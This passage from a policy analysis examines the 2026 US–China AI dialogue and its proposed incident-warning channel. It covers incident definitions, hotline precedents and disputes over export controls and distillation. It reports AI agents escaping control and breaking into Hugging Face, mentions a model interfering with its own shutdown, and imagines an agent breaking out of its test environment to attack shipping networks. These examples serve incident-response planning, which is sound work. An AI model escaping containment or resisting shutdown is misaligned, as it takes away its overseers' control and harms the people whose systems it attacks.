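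China did not respond publicly to the proposal that day, but it had accepted five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published nearly the same wording but promised the next exchange "by November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts.

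The two governments have published nothing else about the agreement, and only one sentence of what they published covers the channel. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

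The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and refers to "SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the channel is not only for extremely advanced systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

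### The session due in November

Bessent described the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also promised a direct channel through which either country could promptly report serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). None of this requires either side to give the other access to its models. The two countries were still establishing the dialogue, according to Shi and Liu's Chinese account of the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026).

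Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, and for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes these remarks but does not mention a session of the dialogue or progress on the channel.

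There appears to be no public record of a November session. Neither government has published a date, a list of participants or a result. The officials may have met privately, treated the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, or missed the deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could clarify what happened.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. It would go well beyond the Lima statement because it would also cover conventional weapons. But according to AsiaOne, Bessent referred to "any military decisions" at one point and "major military actions" at another. Xinhua did not report any such agreement. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it was a call for action and did not mention the military. The Lima statement is firmer because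 both governments published it.

### Why finance officials lead

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, while finance and trade officials ran the ones in New York. Neither government has fully explained the change, but the simplest explanation is that Bessent and He already had a working channel. China's Ministry of Commerce calls the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

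The US Treasury has its own interest in AI safety because banks are an obvious target for models that are good at hacking. Lawder reported in May that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed flaws in their software.

This arrangement gives the talks senior people who meet often, but it also ties AI to trade. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over tariffs could easily delay a meeting about AI incidents. The channel should therefore not depend on Bessent and He. Its staff would need to understand cyberattacks and be on duty at all hours.

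### What counts as an incident

Just after the Washington summit, Berkowitz pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel. Bessent's later phrase, "incidents involving a country's own models", does not settle the question. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads Kimi K3 and uses it to attack an American hospital. The model is Chinese, but Beijing may know less about the attack than Washington does. Whichever government has the information or can stop the system should have to warn the other, wherever the model came from.

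Most existing definitions of an AI incident are based on harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The World Internet Conference similarly distinguishes incidents from near misses. Defining incidents by harm works for collecting statistics, but a warning is most useful before the harm happens.

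The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a better template. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and both the United States and China have joined. A country must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. An AI version could cover cases where an AI system has harmed or may soon harm people or computers in the other country, either by acting outside its operators' control or by carrying out a large attack for someone else.

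The two governments would also need a quick way to apply the definition. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks give officials four yes-or-no questions and require a report within 24 hours if the answer to any two is yes. Questions for AI might be:

- Is the system acting against its operators' instructions, and have they failed to stop it?
- Has it reached computers in the other country, or could it soon do so?
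- Could the other government mistake its actions for a deliberate attack?
- Does it threaten hospitals, power, transport, finance or military systems?

OpenAI's agents would probably have met this test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They were out of control, and Chinese developers publish models on the site, so a warning to Beijing would have made sense even though OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. A model that interferes with its own shutdown inside a sealed evaluation would satisfy the first question at most, so officials could leave it for a regular session of the dialogue.

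The two governments will probably not report some incidents to each other, however they define a reportable incident. If someone stole the weights of a leading American model, China would be among the first suspects, so Washington would be very unlikely to tell Beijing what it knew.

### Contacts, replies and drills

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS whom Lim and Kok quote, wants designated points of contact, a way to classify incidents, and emergency communication procedures. The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what steps would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week after Bessent's speech.

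The contacts should be offices rather than individuals, because people go on holiday and change jobs. Each office should have someone on duty at all hours, because the two sides share few working hours. When it is 9 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco in winter, it is 1 p.m. on Saturday in Beijing. If an attack doubles the number of computers it controls every three hours, a 12-hour delay in the warning gives it time to infect 16 times as many.

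An AI company will usually learn of an incident before its government does, and the government cannot warn the other country until it knows. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the proposal was missing private companies. Each country would have to set a deadline for its own developers to report incidents. China already has a similar deadline for cybersecurity. Rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious incident.

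The receiving government should acknowledge a message within minutes, which a computer can do, and send a proper reply within an agreed time. Sometimes the victim will notice an attack first and ask whether the other country's system is responsible. The governments could agree on three standard replies to that question: "ours", "not ours" and "we do not know yet". The last would be much better than silence, and a junior officer could send it without consulting a minister.

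Both governments should practise the warning process. Unofficial groups have already worked through hypothetical incidents, but those exercises don't test whether a duty officer in Beijing or Washington can find the right form in the middle of the night. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise recommends that the two governments get into the habit of talking before they need to.

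### A warning, written out

Imagine that an American company is testing a programming agent. At 02:10 Universal Time (UTC) on a Saturday, the agent breaks out of its test environment and starts attacking shipping companies, including two in the Chinese port of Ningbo. The company notices at 05:40, cuts off the agent's access to the model at 06:20 and calls the US government. A useful first message to Beijing might read:

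> **Emergency notice 1, 07:00 UTC, Saturday.** Please acknowledge within 15 minutes. An AI agent run by an American company has been attacking computer networks since about 02:10 UTC. Its operators did not intend this, and the United States government did not order or approve it. We know of nine victims, all shipping companies, including two in Ningbo whose names we attach. The agent has stolen passwords. We have seen no attempt to operate cranes or ships but cannot rule it out. The company cut off the agent's access to its model at 06:20 UTC, but programs the agent left on victims' computers are still running and may spread. We attach the 14 internet addresses the agent used and the digital fingerprints of its programs. Please block the addresses, disconnect any computer that contains the programs and keep the logs. Please also switch off remote access in the product named in the attachment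 until its maker issues a fix. We are confident of the times and addresses, but the list of victims is probably incomplete. We will write again at 08:00 UTC. Our duty officer can answer questions in English or Chinese.

The message opens with a denial that the attack was an American operation, because China might take it for one. Beijing has no reason to accept the denial on trust, but it can check much of the rest of the message. Engineers in Ningbo can search their logs for the 14 addresses and see whether the attack became simpler after 06:20, when the model stopped directing it and only fixed programs remained.

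The message leaves out a good deal that the Chinese engineers don't need.

| Left out | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The model's weights and design | Engineers can find and remove the programs without running the model. |
| How the agent escaped | The method could help someone else free an agent. The company can share the lesson after fixing the weakness. |
| The programs themselves | Fingerprints are enough to find exact copies, and nobody can rebuild a program from its fingerprint. |
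| What American intelligence agencies saw | The company's own logs supply the times and addresses. |
| Victims outside China | Their governments can tell them. |

The programs might change as they spread, so that the fingerprints no longer match. The Americans could then describe what the programs do, or send a sample. American export rules on hacking tools already make exceptions for information shared to respond to a cyber incident, so the law should not be much of an obstacle.

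The unpatched flaw is harder to handle. Suppose the agent got in through a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software. The Chinese engineers would want the details, but those details would also help anyone planning to attack the many American companies that use the same software. Chinese rules require companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days, and American officials fear that state hackers could then use them. The message therefore names the product and a way to protect it, without describing the flaw.

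The product's name alone might be enough for a capable hacker, or a capable model, to find the flaw within hours. The Americans could reduce this risk by alerting the software's maker before they alert Beijing and by publishing the protective advice to everyone at about the same time. They would still have to accept some risk, because advice that revealed nothing about the flaw would be too vague to protect anyone.

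A government could abuse the channel by attacking deliberately and then blaming an escaped agent. But it would have to admit that a company under its authority had caused the damage, and provide evidence that the victims could compare with their own logs. The other government could still respond as it saw fit. A warning should give it more information without obliging it to believe the explanation.

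Fear of blame could also stop a government from sending an honest warning. The two sides could agree that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility and that neither will publish it without the other's consent. This would make it easier for an official to send the warning immediately instead of waiting for lawyers, though it would not prevent leaks.

### What happened with earlier hotlines

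Some people have compared the new channel to its best-known precedent, the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Americans had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline was nicknamed the "red telephone" but used teleprinters, and the written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and consult before replying. Operators tested the line every hour.

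In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. A US–China AI agreement could copy both promises, since a warning is more useful if the sender is also trying to stop the system.

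From 1988, centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock, exchanged routine notices about missile launches and arms control inspections. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between the centres for cyber incidents too. Barack Obama's administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The link carried the message reliably but did nothing to settle the dispute.

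A duty to warn also fails when officials want to hide an accident. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. In December 2019 the World Health Organization learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a report by the national government. An escaped AI agent might leave even less for outsiders to detect, especially while it was still copying files and had not damaged anything.

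The direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. The two presidents got a hotline in 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until a week after the bombing. In April 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to get an answer.

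The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, and Beijing refused. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had also cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

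A hotline for cybercrime did no better. Xi and Obama agreed in 2015 to include one in a new dialogue on cybercrime. A successor to that dialogue met in October 2017, then stopped as relations worsened. This hotline is the closest precedent for the AI channel because it also concerned attacks on computers and depended on a series of ministerial talks.

Chinese officials had reasons for not answering. In a crisis, an officer may not dare to speak to the Americans before the Party leadership has decided what to say. Beijing also uses contact as a bargaining tool and withdraws it to show displeasure. Some Chinese strategists argue that a reliable hotline would make the United States bolder, because American forces could operate close to China with less fear of an accident.

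This last reason is weaker for AI. Chinese officials may want American spy plane crews to feel unsafe near Hainan, but they gain nothing if an escaped agent spreads through Ningbo while a message from Washington goes unread. The other two reasons still apply, and the two governments can design the channel to allow for them. The officer on duty needs standing permission to acknowledge a warning and to reply "we do not know yet". The two governments should also promise in writing to keep the channel open during disputes, though either could break that promise.

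China sometimes sends warnings when it can prepare them calmly. In September 2024 it notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. The message was short and factual, and nobody had to make a decision during a crisis.

The AI channel could start with similar messages. Each side might announce a large security exercise involving AI agents, or report that a false alarm is over. Engineers at the two countries' computer emergency centres could handle most of this traffic and call in more senior officials only when a case met the threshold. Exchanging a test message every day would also let each government find out within a day if the other side stopped answering.

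## Does cooperation help a rival more than it helps safety?

American critics fear that cooperating on AI safety would give China know-how or relief from sanctions in return for promises it might not keep. Chinese critics suspect that Washington uses safety to hold back Chinese companies and write the rules alone. Both groups have some evidence for their concerns.

### The American objections

If a safety method also makes models more useful, sharing it helps a competitor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. OpenAI used it in 2022 to produce InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that followed instructions better. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

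But OpenAI published the method, so Chinese developers could learn it without any cooperation agreement. The objection is stronger for unpublished methods, which developers can judge case by case. A better defence against hijacking would make Chinese agents easier to sell, whereas a common form for reporting incidents would not improve anyone's model.

Talks can also reveal secrets. An engineer who asks how to test for an unusual ability may give away that a model in their own country already has it. The Americans have more to lose because their best models are closed. The risk depends on who attends and what they discuss, and it is small when officials are comparing incident forms.

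China wants relief from American restrictions. Alvin Graylin and colleagues report that at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, the most common request from Chinese contacts was for Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for this. Sceptics object that delisting a company gives it real capability in exchange for goodwill. Graylin agrees with them about Beijing's motives but not about the consequences, since Washington could delist a few less sensitive companies on conditions and reverse the decision later.

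The AI talks don't seem to have won China any relief from chip controls. According to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls did not come up at the May summit. He said the September talks excluded them too.

The wider US–China relationship may have done more to weaken export controls than the AI dialogue. In November, Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Nobody has tied that delay to the AI dialogue, but the wish for good relations can evidently weaken controls even when the two governments aren't negotiating over them.

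Beijing's record of keeping promises is mixed. In 2015, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The next year, the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, although the fall had begun before the agreement. In 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the deal allowed. In July 2026, Bessent told Vice Premier He Lifeng that he expected China to "fully meet its commitments" on rare earths and farm goods, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026).

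The harm from a broken promise depends on what the other side gave up in return. If China ignored an agreed form for reporting incidents, the United States would lose very little. If the United States slowed its own training runs in return for a Chinese pledge to do the same, it could lose its lead if China cheated. China's record is therefore a good reason to insist on verification before accepting limits, but it does little to justify refusing to compare test methods.

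Another worry is that China gains influence simply by taking part. Wong (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warns that a country that sets AI standards can strengthen its technological position. But other countries will keep writing standards whether or not Washington takes part, so her argument is also a reason for the United States to participate.

### The accusations of copying

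Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, does not require the rival's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The US government then took up the accusation. On 24 April, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the "extraction and distillation" of American models with foreign governments. The House Select Committee on China had recently published a report, "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", as Xiao recounts. In September, as described earlier, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies by name.

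Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, replies that distillation is a common technique, that its legal status is uncertain, and that American companies have also used it on one another. In her view, Washington has turned a technical dispute into a national security question. This is a reasonable defence of distillation in general, but she doesn't discuss using false accounts to get round a ban.

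The accusations also make it harder to share API access for safety research, because a tester and a copier need the same kind of account. But copying takes far more use. A test with 500 questions, each asked ten times, takes 5,000 exchanges, while the campaign Anthropic described involved 16 million. An American company could therefore give a Chinese safety laboratory an account with a strict limit on use. A rival might still learn something from a few thousand well-chosen answers, so the company would also want to approve the questions.

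The charges have added to resentment in China. A month after Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing the Chinese industry and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation.

### The Chinese objections

The Chinese scholars Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua and Cai Cuihong of Fudan set out their views around the time of the May summit. All three favour talks, and none speaks for the government.

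Xiao's main complaint in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) is that security has become a way to decide who may use advanced technology. She argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now act as gatekeepers and can raise barriers against rivals in the name of national security. She asks Washington to stop viewing every part of AI governance as "technological containment or ideological competition".

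American officials have given her some support. In November, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. But containing China doesn't explain all of Washington's security measures, since the June order on Anthropic's models cut off British users as well as Chinese ones. Beijing uses similar arguments for its own restrictions. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models while Washington considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese ones.

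A second complaint is that chip controls contradict the calls for cooperation. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that if the United States cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because laboratories short of it cut corners on testing.

A shortage of chips could plausibly limit the largest safety tests, and engineers who spend their time adapting models to Chinese chips have less time for other work. But many safety tests are cheap. UK AISI's attempt to get DeepSeek V4 Pro through a simulated network cost about a dollar. Chinese developers might also use extra chips to train stronger models rather than to test for safety, which Graylin says they mostly treat as a compliance matter.

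Cai's (2026) objection in *Shared safety responsibility* is about who writes the rules. She proposes that cooperation be reciprocal, limited to serious risks and open to developing countries. Under her proposal, China could share testing methods and agree on terms, but could not treat one country's test results as an international standard. She also rules out using safety evaluation as an excuse to audit a model's weights, training data or technical design.

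American companies would presumably refuse such audits from China too. Parallel testing would meet Cai's conditions, because each side would keep its own weights and have an equal say in the design. Her conditions would be much harder to reconcile with a deal to limit training, since the most precise ways to check a training run require someone to load the weights.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) is cautious about military cooperation because he thinks mistrust and the difficulty of verification leave little room for openness. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests examining each step of a nuclear decision for risks. Outside the military, he is more ambitious than Xiao and would extend cooperation to unemployment, disaster forecasting and public health. Such projects might build goodwill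 but would do little about dangerous models.

Xiao has also criticised her own side. In September she wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out what it wanted from the new dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda. China will have to propose some rules of its own if it doesn't want to follow American ones.

### The case for talking to a rival

Some former American officials think the talks are worth having even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, calls dialogue a form of "self-preservation". She said in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed.

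Chu added that without contact the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That may persuade a sceptic in Congress, but a Chinese security official would fear that the United States would use contact in this way. The two governments could still learn from each other if they discussed only information that neither could use to do harm, such as how quickly companies must report an incident.

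A better argument for cooperation is that one country's accident can hurt the other, as was also true when the United States shared its designs for nuclear locks. For example, a failure could be mistaken for an attack, and Xiao thinks the speed of AI systems makes this more likely (*Beyond the AI Race*). This argument covers only accidents that could cross a border or start a crisis, so it gives Washington no reason to help a Chinese company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice to people in China.

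The two countries would keep competing while they cooperated. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in China Daily (2026), thinks they can "compete vigorously in AI while taking practical steps to reduce shared risks". Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and would begin with exchanges on testing, shared terms and joint exercises. Graylin points to the rules that the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 to prevent incidents at sea as a precedent. The navies expected to remain enemies but wanted to avoid collisions.

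### Who gains from a shared method

Suppose an American laboratory invents a monitor that cuts off AI agents when they try to leave their test environment. If Chinese developers used it, fewer of their agents would escape and damage American computers. But the monitor would also speed up Chinese research, because developers who trust it can leave more agents working unattended.

The net gain to the United States from sharing the monitor is D − m × V, where D is the damage in the United States that the monitor prevents, m is the number of months by which it speeds up Chinese progress, and V is the harm to the United States from each of those months.

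The figures in the table are invented and are in billions of dollars. D rises with China's position, on the assumption that more capable agents do more damage when they escape. V is highest when the two countries are level, because a month could then determine which one leads.

| China's position | D | V | US gain with no speed-up | With half a month | With two months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
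| Behind | 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Level | 2 | 3 | +2 | +0.5 | −4 |
| Ahead | 4 | 2 | +4 | +3 | 0 |

In this example, the size of the speed-up matters more than China's position. The United States gains from sharing whatever China's position if the speed-up is half a month or less, but loses or at best breaks even if it is two months.

The value of a month, V, matters just as much. If V were ten times higher, even half a month's speed-up would make sharing a loss in every row. People who believe that the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the rest put V extremely high, so they will oppose sharing almost anything that helps China move faster. Babic and Wong (2026), who call the "AI race" a misnomer, would presumably put it much lower. If a method adds no speed, V drops out of the sum, and this disagreement no longer affects whether to share the method.

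Cooperation can leave the United States better off even if China gains more. Suppose the monitor prevents twice as much damage in China as in the United States, and China gains whatever the United States loses from the speed-up. With half a month's speed-up, China would gain $2.5 billion, $5.5 billion or $9 billion, depending on its position, and the United States would gain $0.5 billion, $0.5 billion or $3 billion, respectively. A US government that cared only about the gap between the two countries would refuse, but it would then face more escaped agents.

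The first row is probably closest to the present. American and British testers estimated that the leading Chinese models they tested in 2026 were roughly four to eight months behind, and the introduction to an interview with Cai published by Fudan University also says that Chinese models trail the best American ones. D is the least certain figure, because the monitor might prevent little damage, or even cause some, if Chinese laboratories took it as permission to run riskier agents.

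### Whether export controls and cooperation conflict

Withholding chips could help safety talks by giving the United States something to trade. Bessent seems to believe America's lead puts it in a strong position. In May he said the two countries were discussing guardrails because the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced industry, according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*.

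Chips work as leverage only if China wants them and the United States is willing to sell them. Neither condition clearly held in 2026. Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 for a 25 per cent fee, but Bessent said in November that Chinese orders had been scarce. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that easing chip controls no longer looked like a top priority for Beijing, which wants its companies to use Chinese hardware.

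Chinese laboratories want chips better than the H200. Graylin reports that they still train their strongest models largely on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, through partners outside China. Washington could in principle offer to tolerate some of this access in return for safety commitments. Instead, it moved to restrict this access on 16 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply an overseas data centre if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips provide. The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's framework on AI exports, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

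The opposite view is that export controls remove China's reason to talk. According to The Wire China, some American experts think the controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance. Chinese contacts also told Graylin that they doubted the United States would honour an agreement.

The talks nevertheless survived several new restrictions. China agreed to the dialogue in September, less than three weeks after the American accusations of copying. In November, Beijing threatened countermeasures against the data-centre rule the day after it came out, and two days later Xi welcomed Trump in Shenzhen. Ng describes the meeting as warm, but with large disputes over chips unresolved. But there is no public record of the dialogue session promised for November, and the new rule may be one reason.

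On this evidence, the controls have neither secured Chinese cooperation on safety nor ended it. Fear of new models seems to have done more to bring the two governments together. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos "spooked" American officials into opening the dialogue. Chips might still matter in a larger agreement, such as one limiting training runs, but neither government has publicly proposed such an agreement.

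The dialogue has not slowed the restrictions either. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) hoped in July that the dialogue would offer both countries a way out of the escalating conflict over AI. By the end of November, China had drafted export controls on its models, and the United States had barred civilian agencies from using Chinese AI and tightened its chip rules.

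Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the controls can buy time but can't determine who leads in AI. It notes that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. If that argument is right, Washington should expect to need Chinese cooperation on safety even if its controls work as intended.

The most direct conflict may be over timing. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Publishing a rule a week later would be a small concession, but the request could become an excuse for not acting against a smuggler for months. A fixed schedule of meetings between technical staff would help, because neither government would have to choose between enforcing its rules and keeping the next meeting.
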